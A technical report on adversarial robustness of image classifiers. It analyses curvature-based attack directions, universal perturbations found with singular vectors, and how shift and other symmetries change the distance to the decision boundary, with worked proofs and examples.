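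To find these directions, the researchers started with images that a network did not assign to a given class and used the DeepFool attack to move each one to the boundary of that class. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it. At each boundary point, the researchers computed the Hessian of the difference between the two class scores. They averaged these Hessians and ranked the eigenvectors of the result by curvature.

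Moving along the most curved directions had a consistent effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes changed the prediction to "frog", largely regardless of the starting picture. Moving along the flattest directions hardly changed the class scores over a wide range of strengths.

The researchers then kept only the part of each picture that lay in a chosen set of directions. A relatively small number of curved directions was often enough to determine the network's decision, while the flattest directions were much less useful. They also measured how much of the length of several kinds of attack lay in the same sets of directions. The sets that preserved more accuracy also contained more of the attacks.

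Curvature is an indirect way to find the directions a network uses. For a linear classifier, every direction is flat, including the one that determines the class. The method works here because the strongly curved directions also had large first derivatives, which was observed but is not mathematically necessary. The researchers therefore tried a simpler method and took the singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations. The strongest of these directions preserved accuracy on ordinary pictures, which the method did not guarantee. Attacks also lie in these directions, which is unsurprising because the directions were computed from attacks.

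They also restricted the DeepFool attack to chosen subspaces. It succeeded with small changes in subspaces that contained much of the images' recognisable content, but needed larger changes in others.

This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' result. Their fifty attack directions lie largely in directions to which the network is insensitive at the picture itself, but those directions can still matter for classification overall.

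If attacks and classification share directions, removing the directions that attacks use should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. They shrank the pictures from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and perturbations designed for the original network changed the label of only 41.65% of the pictures. Perturbations ten times as large changed 88.30%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the pictures' average norm. Attacks designed for the shrunken pictures were as efficient as before.

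### How training data determine which directions matter

Jetley and colleagues show that classification and attacks share directions, but they do not show why a network uses them. To find out, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the training data in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They call a direction discriminative if the data contain information about the class along it. They measured the distance to the decision boundary when the attack may move only within a chosen subspace.

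In the first experiment, the inputs had 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained random noise unrelated to the class. A network trained on these data classified every test input correctly.

| Directions available to the attack | Median boundary distance |
|---|---|
| The discriminative direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 27.90 |
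| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 |

The network was much less sensitive to the noise directions, but not completely invariant to them. A flat boundary tilted by about 11 degrees would give the same ratio between the first two distances. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that even a linear model that separates the data perfectly would show finite distances in the noise directions. The table also shows that the choice of directions matters, because a random subspace usually has a small component along the discriminative direction, which hides much of the contrast.

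Nobody knows in advance which directions are discriminative in real photographs, so the researchers divided pictures into frequency bands. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. The distances were more even for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

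To separate the influence of the data from that of the network design, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely swapped too, though not exactly. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which made those directions data-empty. Networks trained on the filtered pictures became insensitive to high frequencies, and their accuracy on the original test pictures fell by only about 3 percentage points. A network trained on the original pictures reached only 27.45% accuracy on filtered ones.

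The CIFAR-10 distances are similar in every frequency band. If the boundary is flat, this means that the gradient also has similar strength in every band, like white noise. Smoothness alone would then predict an overlap close to chance in the rotation experiment, where the measured overlap was one eighth of chance. This weakens the smoothness explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a different network, and the five strongest shared gradient patterns may be rougher than the gradients as a whole.

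A small change in the training data can also reverse which directions a network ignores. The researchers built data with two usable features. The first separated the classes with a single straight cut, but the gap between them was small. The second had larger gaps, but the classes alternated along it, so separating them took many cuts. When the size of the first feature was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and relied on the second. Above 0.5, the network suddenly switched to the first. Its test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, so you could not tell from accuracy alone which direction was open to attack.

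Adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. The training perturbations lay mostly in low frequencies, but the distance to the decision boundary grew most along high frequencies. Changing the training images in one set of directions therefore made the network less sensitive in perpendicular directions. Angles measured after training can't show this kind of dependence.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

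The recent measurements compare other pairs of subspaces, but they help interpret the rotation experiment. Paiton and colleagues tested 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by their attack directions. The decision boundary was usually close along these directions too, and its distance grew slowly as they added dimensions, up to fifty. The five dimensions that Kamath and colleagues compared may therefore cover only a small part of the directions an attacker can use on a single image.

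Such subspaces are also local. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a subspace of attack directions for each input directly from the network's parameters. The description becomes less accurate for larger perturbations, which is consistent with the input leaving the region where the network is linear. Networks also differ in how many directions attacks use. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks on an ordinary model were spread over all 20 singular directions examined, while attacks on a more compressible model concentrated on a few strong ones.

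Models can also be sensitive to different directions at the same picture, so the direction that affects one model most may barely affect another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* examined 14 standard networks, each with an added linear layer that predicts brain responses to photographs. For each model, McNeal and Ratan Murty computed the Jacobian of the predicted responses at 50 brain locations and took the subspace spanned by its top 50 singular vectors. The subspaces of standard models had little overlap with one another, and a single-step attack that strongly changed one model's predictions had little effect on the others. The subspaces of adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of standard models.

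Low overlap is expected by chance here too. The images have 150,528 dimensions, so two random 50-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.03%, measured by mean squared cosine. Values near zero therefore show that the sensitive directions of standard models have little in common, but not that they overlap less than chance would predict. The attack results are stronger evidence because they directly measure the effect on the other models.

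In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled inputs for each class to which a network assigns a probability above 0.9, and found the directions in which these inputs vary most. The network ignores these directions only in a broad sense, because it may respond to a change as long as it remains confident of the class. They then compared these directions with the main directions of variation in natural pictures. The alignment was no better than a random baseline for standard networks and slightly better for the most robust ones.

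For standard networks, the sampling method may explain much of this result. Each search started from uniform random noise and climbed the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough to pass the threshold, so the final samples are still mostly noise. Their variances along different directions cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12 (about 0.083). Noise varies about equally in every direction, so its main directions are close to arbitrary, and we would expect alignment at the chance level.

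## Why do symmetric models have symmetric attack directions?

The universal attack in the rotation experiment was a single pattern computed from 100 gradients, yet it raised the error rate across the test set. This can only work if the attack directions for different pictures have something in common. Part of what they share comes from the model's symmetry. If shifting a picture never changes the model's output, then an attack that works on a picture still works when both are shifted, and the directions that work best on average have the same symmetry.

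### One perturbation for many pictures

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the network's label for a photograph, they added the smallest extra change that would, then brought the total back within a limit on its norm. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the labels that six ImageNet networks predicted for 78% to 94% of new photographs.

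At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, a random vector fooled CaffeNet, one of these networks, on 10% of photographs, while the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. If the decision boundary were oriented independently around each photograph, a universal perturbation would need a norm of roughly 20,000, about the norm at which random noise fools the network on a typical photograph.

To look for directions shared by attacks on different photographs, the researchers computed the shortest attack on each of many photographs and stacked these attacks in a matrix. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors, so most attack directions lie near a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular vectors fooled the model on nearly 38% of new photographs. The subspace therefore explains part of the effect, but a well-chosen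 direction within it fools the model much more often than a random one.

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove lower bounds on the fooling rate of any subspace. The bounds depend on how well the subspace aligns with the model's gradients and on each input's margin divided by the length of the gradient at that input. A universal perturbation is the case where the subspace is one-dimensional.

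### Finding shared directions with singular vectors

Singular vectors can also produce the attack directly. Suppose the rows of a matrix are the gradients g₁, …, gₙ of the model's output at n pictures. For a unit vector v, the sum of (gᵢ · v)² measures how strongly a small step along v affects the output across all n pictures. The top singular vector maximises this sum.

*Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020) describes SVD-Universal, which uses this vector as the perturbation. The rows can be gradients or the perturbations produced by another attack, such as DeepFool. Once the rows are computed, the method needs no further access to the network. On two ImageNet networks, 64 images were enough to reach fooling rates comparable to those of earlier universal attacks. The universal attack in the rotation experiment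 used this method.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, target an inner layer instead. They stack that layer's Jacobians at 64 photographs into one matrix and look for the perturbation that changes the layer's activations most under an ℓ∞ budget. Storing the matrix would take about 30 terabytes, so they use a version of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and compute these products without writing out the matrix. At a budget of 10 out of 255, their best perturbations changed the predicted label on 60% of photographs for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. But the layer with the larger singular value did not always give the better attack, so a large change inside the network does not necessarily change the label.

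Researchers now also apply these ideas to models other than image classifiers. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a universal direction in a similar way for networks that recover messages from noisy signals. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes universal attacks on vision-language driving systems as previously untested.

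### Boundaries that curve the same way

Singular vectors have no preferred sign, so these methods treat v and −v as equivalent. But the sign matters for a linear classifier with two equally common classes. A step along v moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so v can fool at most half of the pictures.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017; later renamed *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*) compares flat and curved boundaries. For the flat case, it assumes that every picture is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and that all the shortest attacks lie in an m-dimensional subspace. It proves that some vector v with a length of order √m changes the classifier's label for most pictures, if the attacker may choose between v and −v for each one. For a linear classifier with ten classes,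 m is 9. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the bound becomes too loose to explain how short real universal perturbations are.

When the decision boundary curves around a picture, a step in either direction along the same line can change the model's label. Consider the plane that contains the picture's shortest attack and a perpendicular direction v. Suppose that, within this plane, the region where the label stays the same fits inside a circle of radius R that touches the boundary at the point nearest the picture. If that point is at distance 1, a step along v or −v leaves the circle after a length of √(2R − 1). For R = 5, that is 3 times the distance to the boundary. If most pictures share a subspace in which the boundary curves around them like this, a random vector from that subspace changes the label of most of them. The paper proves this for a quadratic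 model of the boundary.

To test this, the researchers averaged Hessians near 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, as Jetley and colleagues later did, and took the directions of strongest curvature towards the picture. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions fooled a small convolutional network on nearly 85% of unseen pictures, at one fifth of the length that random noise needs. Those from the subspace of shortest attacks fooled it less often. These fooling rates are direct measurements, so they do not depend on the curvature formulas that Paiton and colleagues dispute.

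The sign also made little difference in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, where the striped pattern raised the score for "frog" whether the researchers added or subtracted it. If the response were purely first-order, adding the pattern and subtracting it would move the score in opposite directions.

### From symmetric outputs to symmetric attacks

None of this has used symmetry yet. Let f be one logit or margin, and let g be the matrix of a symmetry such as a circular shift, a reflection or a quarter turn. These transformations only rearrange pixels, so g is orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and that its transpose gᵀ undoes it. If f(gx) = f(x) for every input x, differentiating both sides gives gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x), and therefore

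∇f(gx) = g∇f(x).

Shifting a picture shifts its gradient in the same way. Attacks shift with the picture too, because f(gx + gr) = f(g(x + r)) = f(x + r). If all the logits are invariant and r changes the label of x, then gr has the same length as r and changes the label of gx. This is exact for steps of any size, however curved the boundary is, so every picture in an orbit is the same distance from the boundary.

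Wang and colleagues prove that the margin's gradient has the same length throughout an orbit, and conclude that equivariant networks have stronger robustness guarantees. Equal gradient lengths alone don't show this, since a network could be equally easy to fool everywhere on the orbit. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) uses symmetry in a more limited way, showing that if a model has the same equivariances as its task, proving robustness for that task reduces to proving ordinary adversarial robustness. The result also applies to attacks.

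### Averaging over the data

A universal attack has to work on many pictures, so the relevant object is an average. Define

M = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where E is the average over the data. The entry of M for two pixels is the average product of the gradient's values there. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared first-order effect of a step along v. The top eigenvector of M is what SVD-Universal would find if it had unlimited pictures and used the gradients of f.

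Now suppose that the data are symmetric too, so that gx is as likely to occur as x. Replacing x with gx then leaves the average unchanged:

M = E[∇f(gx) ∇f(gx)ᵀ] = g E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ] gᵀ = gMgᵀ.

Multiplying on the right by g gives Mg = gM, so M commutes with the symmetry. If v is an eigenvector with Mv = λv, then M(gv) = gMv = λ(gv), so gv is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The symmetry therefore maps each eigenspace (all the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue) to itself.

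For circular shifts, this nearly determines the eigenvectors. A one-pixel shift of an n-pixel signal has n different eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are unique up to scaling. Any matrix that commutes with the shift therefore has the same eigenvectors. These are the Fourier modes, waves that fit into the signal a whole number of times. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue of M, because shifting one produces a mixture of both. In colour images, shift symmetry determines the wave but not its mixture of red, green and blue.

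For the four-pixel signal, suppose that the entries of M are 4 on the diagonal, −1 for neighbouring pixels (counting the two ends as neighbours) and 0 for opposite pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pixel 2 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Pixel 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Multiplying M by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2 in every position, so the constant signal has eigenvalue 2. For the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1), the first entry is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6 and the others follow the same pattern with alternating signs. If the neighbouring entries are +1 instead, the order reverses:

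| Direction | Eigenvalue, neighbours −1 | Eigenvalue, neighbours +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| Slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Slow wave (0, 1, 0, −1) | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 |

If neighbouring entries are negative, the gradient tends to change sign from one pixel to the next, so the model is most sensitive to fine alternating patterns, whereas a model with positive entries is most sensitive to overall brightness. Both models are shift-invariant and have the same candidate directions, but training has left those directions in opposite orders of sensitivity.

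The network's architecture also affects the ranking. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on linearly separable data. Many networks found the data surprisingly hard to learn when the classes differed along certain directions, and the directions they learned most easily were specific to each architecture.

The commuting argument also applies to curvature shared across inputs. If H is the Hessian at x, the Hessian at gx is gHgᵀ, so the average Hessian also commutes with g. In an exactly symmetric model, the directions of shared curvature would also be waves. This fits the striped "frog" pattern, which came from an average Hessian.

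### Why universal perturbations are not constant images

Averaging the gradient without squaring it gives a more restrictive result. Let m = E[∇f(x)]. Replacing x with gx gives m = gm, so every g leaves the average gradient unchanged. For circular shifts, m is therefore an image with one constant value per colour channel, and the small universal step that raises a logit fastest on average is a uniform change of brightness or tint. A shift-invariant linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it responds only to the constant component of a perturbation.

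Published universal perturbations, by contrast, are highly textured. One reason is that the average gradient can be small even when the individual gradients are large. For example, a gradient of (3, −2, 1, −1) at one signal has a length of about 3.9. Averaging it over the four shifts cancels everything except the constant part, leaving (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has a length of only 0.5.

An untargeted attack also doesn't need to move a logit the same way in every picture. A wave may raise a logit in one picture and lower it in the next, and both changes can produce a wrong label. With many classes, many other logits might exceed the predicted class's logit. M squares the effects, so increases and decreases don't cancel.

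This doesn't explain targeted universal perturbations, which push most pictures towards the same class. To first order, the average effect of v on the target's logit is m · v, which is zero for any pattern whose values sum to zero in each colour channel. If the symmetry were exact, such a pattern could raise the average logit only through the logit's nonlinearity over a finite step, such as the curvature that the shared-curvature account describes.

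### Are real networks sensitive to waves?

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested a closely related prediction. They proved that a stack of linear convolutional layers has singular vectors that are each made of a single Fourier wave, if the layers process every position and wrap around at the edges. Because real networks are nonlinear, Tsuzuku and Sato then tried single waves as universal perturbations, choosing the frequency by trial.

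On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 10/255, the best wave fooled four convolutional networks on 51% to 82% of pictures, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise. On ImageNet, a single wave fooled four architectures on 35% to 50% of photographs. The best perturbations from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2016 work, chosen separately for each architecture, reached 46% to 65%, so the waves capture much, but not all, of the vulnerability. But on MNIST, the waves fooled three of the four networks on fewer than 1% of digits.

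A fully connected control network, which has no built-in shift symmetry, usually had no especially sensitive frequencies when trained on the same datasets. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from the convolutional design and not only from the images. The ranking of frequencies differed between datasets and architectures. On ImageNet, low and middle frequencies were the most effective, and the 2016 perturbations were also concentrated there.

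Shared symmetry may help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Fourier modes span the entire input space, so two networks could have the same candidate attack directions but differ in which ones they are most sensitive to. If they are most sensitive to similar ones, that must come from similar data, training or design. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models behave similarly near the picture, the overlap between their most sensitive subspaces has a lower bound.

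### Do universal perturbations survive being moved?

In a symmetric model, shifted copies of a universal perturbation should work as well as the original, even if the perturbation isn't a single wave. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. If δ fools the model on most pictures, it should also fool it on most shifted pictures. Shifting the perturbed picture back turns "shifted picture plus δ" into "original picture plus shifted δ". An invariant model gives both the same label, so the shifted δ should fool it on most of the original pictures.

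They tested this with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten broad classes. They computed perturbations that push pictures towards "bird", shifted them with wrap-around, and added them to 256 test pictures. The success rate of perturbations made for a single picture fell to the chance level of 10% when they were shifted by more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after shifts of various sizes, though the paper calls them only "somewhat robust". Results without wrap-around were similar.

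The failure of the single-picture attacks also fits the theory, because a shifted attack only has to work on the shifted picture. The researchers made the universal perturbations from a fixed set of pictures without added shifts, so they did not directly build in the property.

Kamath and colleagues found similar evidence for rotations. When they attacked their rotation-trained networks with a universal perturbation computed from rotated test pictures, the error rate on such pictures was almost the same as on upright ones. However, *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) finds that ordinary universal perturbations are not reliably robust to transformations such as rotation and contrast changes, and introduces perturbations that are up to 23% more robust. Standard networks are not exactly invariant to these transformations, and the symmetry argument doesn't cover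 contrast changes because they also change the perturbation's length.

### Padding and striding

Even for shifts, the assumptions hold only approximately. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a shifted photograph is less likely than the original. Most networks also pad the edges of a picture with zeros instead of wrapping around, so they respond differently to a pattern near the edge than to the same pattern in the middle.

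Striding weakens the symmetry further. A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position, so its output is guaranteed to shift with the input only when the input shifts by an even number of pixels. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the layer's singular vectors can then combine waves that look identical at the coarser spacing. In the four-pixel example, the constant and alternating signals can mix. Half their sum is (1, 0, 1, 0), which changes only the pixels that a layer might keep.

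The strides in a standard ResNet multiply to 32, so for a photograph 224 pixels wide, exact symmetry would allow up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 frequencies to mix in one singular vector. Single waves must therefore succeed partly because of approximate symmetry under smaller shifts. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) tested four ImageNet networks for this symmetry by shifting 1,000 photographs by up to 10 pixels in each direction. The average loss varied smoothly, and the paper treated the networks as nearly invariant to shifts of this size. However, an average can hide changes in individual photographs, and the test didn't cover larger shifts.

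## Why can building in a symmetry bring the decision boundary closer?

Symmetry restricts the form of a model's shared attack directions and also affects how far an attacker has to move along them. This effect can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier. Singla and colleagues prove that a shift-invariant linear classifier can separate classes only by each image's average brightness. Its only attack direction is therefore the constant image, which shifts leave unchanged.

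### A linear classifier can use only brightness

A linear classifier multiplies the input x by a weight vector w of length 1 and compares the result, w · x, with a threshold T. Let u be any training signal from one class and v any training signal from the other, each with d pixels. Write uˢ for u circularly shifted by s places, and suppose that the classifier labels every shift correctly, so that w · uˢ < T and w · vˢ > T for every s. Define the brightness component of a signal as

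b(x) = (sum of the entries of x)/√d.

The proof compares the classifier's scores with their averages over all shifts.

1. Over the d shifts of u, each entry of u visits each position once. The average of w · uˢ is therefore (sum of w)(sum of u)/d, which equals b(w)b(u).
2. Every w · uˢ is below T, so their average is too. The average for v is above T by the same reasoning, which gives b(w)b(u) < T < b(w)b(v). Hence b(w) is not zero, and brightness alone separates the classes. We can name the classes so that b(w) is positive and every v is brighter than every u.
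3. The gap between the shifts of u and v is the smallest w · vˢ minus the largest w · uˢ. The smallest value is at most the average and the largest is at least the average, so the gap is at most b(w)(b(v) − b(u)).
4. For a vector of length 1, b(w) is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all entries of w are equal. That constant w reaches the bound, because shifting a signal does not change its sum.

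The widest possible gap, which Singla and colleagues call the margin, is therefore the difference in brightness component between the closest pair of signals from opposite classes. The best boundary runs through the middle of this gap, so the closest signals are half the gap away from the boundary.

The shortest attack on this classifier changes all pixels equally. Changing the input in any direction perpendicular to the constant image, including every orbit direction, has no effect on the output, however large the change.

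### One white dot and one black dot

Singla and colleagues apply the theorem to a problem with one picture per class. One picture has a white dot (1) on a grey background (0), and the other has a black dot (−1) in the same place.

The two pictures are 2 apart, so without invariance the best linear boundary is at distance 1 from each. The shortest attack turns the dot grey, which leaves an empty picture. With shift invariance, the brightness components are 1/√d and −1/√d, and the boundary distance falls to 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 pixel picture, d is 784 and the distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. The shortest attack now darkens every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one grey level on a 0 to 255 scale.

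Trained networks gave similar results. A gradient-based attack on a fully connected network needed a change of length close to 1, and the attacked pictures looked plain grey. For a shift-invariant convolutional network, the attack needed a change of length only about 1/√d, and a person would still see the original dot in the attacked pictures.

This comparison measures robustness only at the two training pictures, which favours the network without invariance. Its best linear classifier uses a single pixel, so a white dot at any of the other 783 positions gets a score of zero and lies exactly on the boundary. More generally, Chen and Zhu (2023) prove in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* that if we also count transformed copies of the training pictures, the invariant linear classifier's worst-case margin is never smaller than the ordinary one's. For the dots, the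 margin is 0.036 with invariance and 0 without it. Singla and colleagues' conclusion that invariance can reduce robustness is right for the training pictures alone, while Chen and Zhu's conclusion that it improves robustness is right when the transformed copies are included.

### Other symmetry groups

The same proof works for any finite group G of orthogonal matrices. Define the group average as

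P = (1/|G|) Σ g,

where the sum runs over all matrices g in the group and |G| is their number. Multiplying P by any member of the group only reorders the sum, so Px is always a fixed vector. If x is already fixed, Px = x. P is also symmetric, because the transpose of each g is its inverse, which is in the group too. P is therefore the perpendicular projection onto the fixed directions, as Chen and Zhu also show.

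Averaging w · gx over the group gives w · Px, which equals Pw · Px. As before, replacing w with Pw, rescaled to length 1, never narrows the gap. The weight vector of the best linear classifier is therefore a fixed vector, and so is the shortest attack on that classifier. If the group contains the matrix that reverses the sign of every pixel, the only fixed vector is zero, so no invariant linear classifier can separate anything.

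How much boundary distance is lost depends on how much of the difference between the classes survives the projection. For a dot that every non-trivial transformation moves, P spreads the dot evenly over |G| positions, which leaves a vector of length 1/√|G|. This report's calculations for 28-by-28 pictures are as follows:

| Symmetry | Transformations | Independent fixed directions | Boundary distance |
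|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 784 | 1 |
| Left-right reflection | 2 | 392 | 0.707 |
| Quarter turns | 4 | 196 | 0.5 |
| Circular shifts | 784 | 1 | 0.036 |

Chen and Zhu study networks with several linear layers, each built to respect a symmetry. They prove that if an invariant linear classifier can separate the data, training with infinitely small gradient steps finds the best such classifier. An ordinary linear network trained on all transformed copies of the data learns the same classifier, so in this setting the symmetry can be either built in or learned from the data.

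### Infinitely wide networks

Real networks are not linear, so Singla and colleagues study the limit of an infinitely wide hidden layer, where the mathematics is tractable. As the layer gets wider, each weight changes less during training. In the infinite limit, training with squared loss gives the same predictions as kernel regression. A kernel is a function k(z, x) that measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the output at z as a weighted sum of z's similarities to the training inputs. The kernel that corresponds to a network is its neural tangent kernel.

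For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms, the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π)(2 z · x (π − φ) + |z||x| sin φ),

where φ is the angle between z and x. Suppose the training set consists of x with label 1 and −x with label −1, as in the dot problem. By symmetry, the two weights are equal and opposite, so the prediction is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). The angle between z and −x is π − φ, which has the same sine, so the sine terms cancel. The angles in the other terms cancel as well, leaving

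k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z · x.

The nonlinear kernel has produced a linear boundary, perpendicular to x. For a dot, its distance is 1.

The convolutional network applies its filters to every patch of the picture, wraps around at the edges and averages over all positions. Its kernel is the average of k over all pairs of patches, one from z and one from x. By the same cancellation, the prediction is proportional to the sum of the dot products of all these pairs. Each pixel appears once at each position within a patch, so the sum is the patch size times (sum of z)(sum of x). The prediction's sign therefore depends only on whether the average brightness of z is on the same side of grey as that of x. The boundary is again linear, but it is now 1/√d from a dot.

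The averaging step has the same effect as training on shifted pictures. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that regression with this kind of averaged kernel gives exactly the same predictions as regression with the original kernel after adding every circular shift of every training picture to the training set. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves a related equivalence for finite groups, which applies to the average prediction of infinitely many wide networks.

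The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires a two-layer network with infinite width and no biases, a regression that fits the training labels exactly, and a training set of one picture and its negative. The picture's average brightness must also differ from grey, or the convolutional kernel could not distinguish it from its negative. Singla and colleagues trained networks that did not meet these assumptions and still found distances near 1/√d. They also found that more shift-invariant networks trained on real images were less robust, but average brightness rarely separates real classes, so the linear theorem can't explain those results by itself.

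### Is the invariance itself to blame?

A shift-invariant classifier does not have to be linear, so we calculate how far away its boundary could be without that restriction. The calculations in this subsection are our own.

An invariant classifier that labels both training pictures correctly also labels the dots correctly at every other position. A white dot and a black dot at different positions are √2 apart. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, so at least one of them is within √2/2 (about 0.707) of the boundary. All dots of the same colour are equally far from the boundary because they lie on one orbit. The classifier therefore cannot keep both colours more than 0.707 from the boundary.

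Some classifiers reach this limit. Take the sign of the sum of the cubed pixel values. Shifting a picture only reorders the terms, so the classifier is exactly invariant, and it gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. To reach the boundary from a white dot, an attacker can lower the dot from 1 to 1 − a and make other pixels negative until their cubes cancel what remains. For a given sum of cubes, the change is shortest if a single pixel carries all of it, because cubing shrinks small values much more than squaring does. That pixel must fall to −(1 − a), so the squared length of the whole attack is

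a² + (1 − a)².

The length is smallest at a = ½, where it is √½, or about 0.707, at any image size. The attacked picture has a half-strength white dot and a half-strength black dot. A classifier that sums the pixels without cubing them is vulnerable to an attack spread over the whole picture, because 784 tiny changes add up to as much as one large change.

| Classifier | Shift-invariant? | Boundary distance | With 784 pixels |
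|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier for the two training pictures | No | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of the summed cubes | Yes | 1/√2 | 0.707 |
| Sign of the summed pixels | Yes | 1/√d | 0.036 |

The symmetry accounts for the fall in distance from 1 to 0.707, and the linear boundary accounts for the remaining factor of about 20. The argument for the 0.707 limit uses only the correct labels of the shifted dots, so any classifier that gets them all right, invariant or not, must have at least one dot within 0.707 of its boundary.

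For both invariant classifiers, the gradient has constant length along each orbit, so this property, which Wang and colleagues rely on, can't explain why only one of the classifiers is robust.

The limit generalises to other finite groups of orthogonal matrices. A rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest transformed copy of a training picture is invariant, because the transformations preserve distances. Its boundary is at least half the smallest distance between orbits of opposite classes away from every training picture. For the dots, the rule checks the sign of the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values. It also does better than the cubes against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, with a boundary distance of 0.5, compared with about 0.098 for the cubes and 0.0013 for the plain sum.

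The brightest-pixel score is a max filter, which takes the largest dot product between a template and any transformed copy of the input. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) introduced these filters as invariants that can be stable under small changes. *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) reports that, for finite groups, a set of max filters that gives different outputs for different orbits also preserves the distances between orbits up to constant factors. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) extends this to a larger class of maps, including invariant ReLU networks without biases. But the constants may be poor. A bound for randomly chosen templates grows faster than the square of the number of transformations, so it guarantees very little for 784 shifts.

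### Why do networks end up with the fragile boundary?

In the dot problem, the architecture is part of the reason. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, start from the fact that a ReLU unit outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value. A two-layer network without biases therefore computes a linear function plus an even function, which has the same value at x and −x.

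This rules out a robust solution when the whole network is shift-invariant, because its linear part must then be a multiple of the pixel sum. Subtracting 1/d from every pixel of the white dot's picture gives a picture p whose pixels sum to zero. The linear part is zero at both p and −p, and the even part is the same at both, so the network gives them the same label. But p and −p are each only 1/√d from the white and black dots' pictures, respectively. If the network labels the two dots differently, at least one of their pictures is therefore within 1/√d of the boundary, whatever the network's width and however it was trained.

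Adding biases removes this obstacle. Consider a convolutional network that looks at one pixel at a time and computes

Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − ¼) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ¼)].

The network ignores pixels within ¼ of grey, so tiny changes spread over the picture no longer add up. Dimming a white dot until its score is zero takes a change of length 0.75. Cancelling the score with n other pixels takes a change of length at least (1 + (n − 1)/4)/√(n + 1), which is smallest at n = 1, where it equals 0.707. A simple invariant network can therefore be as robust as any invariant classifier on this problem.

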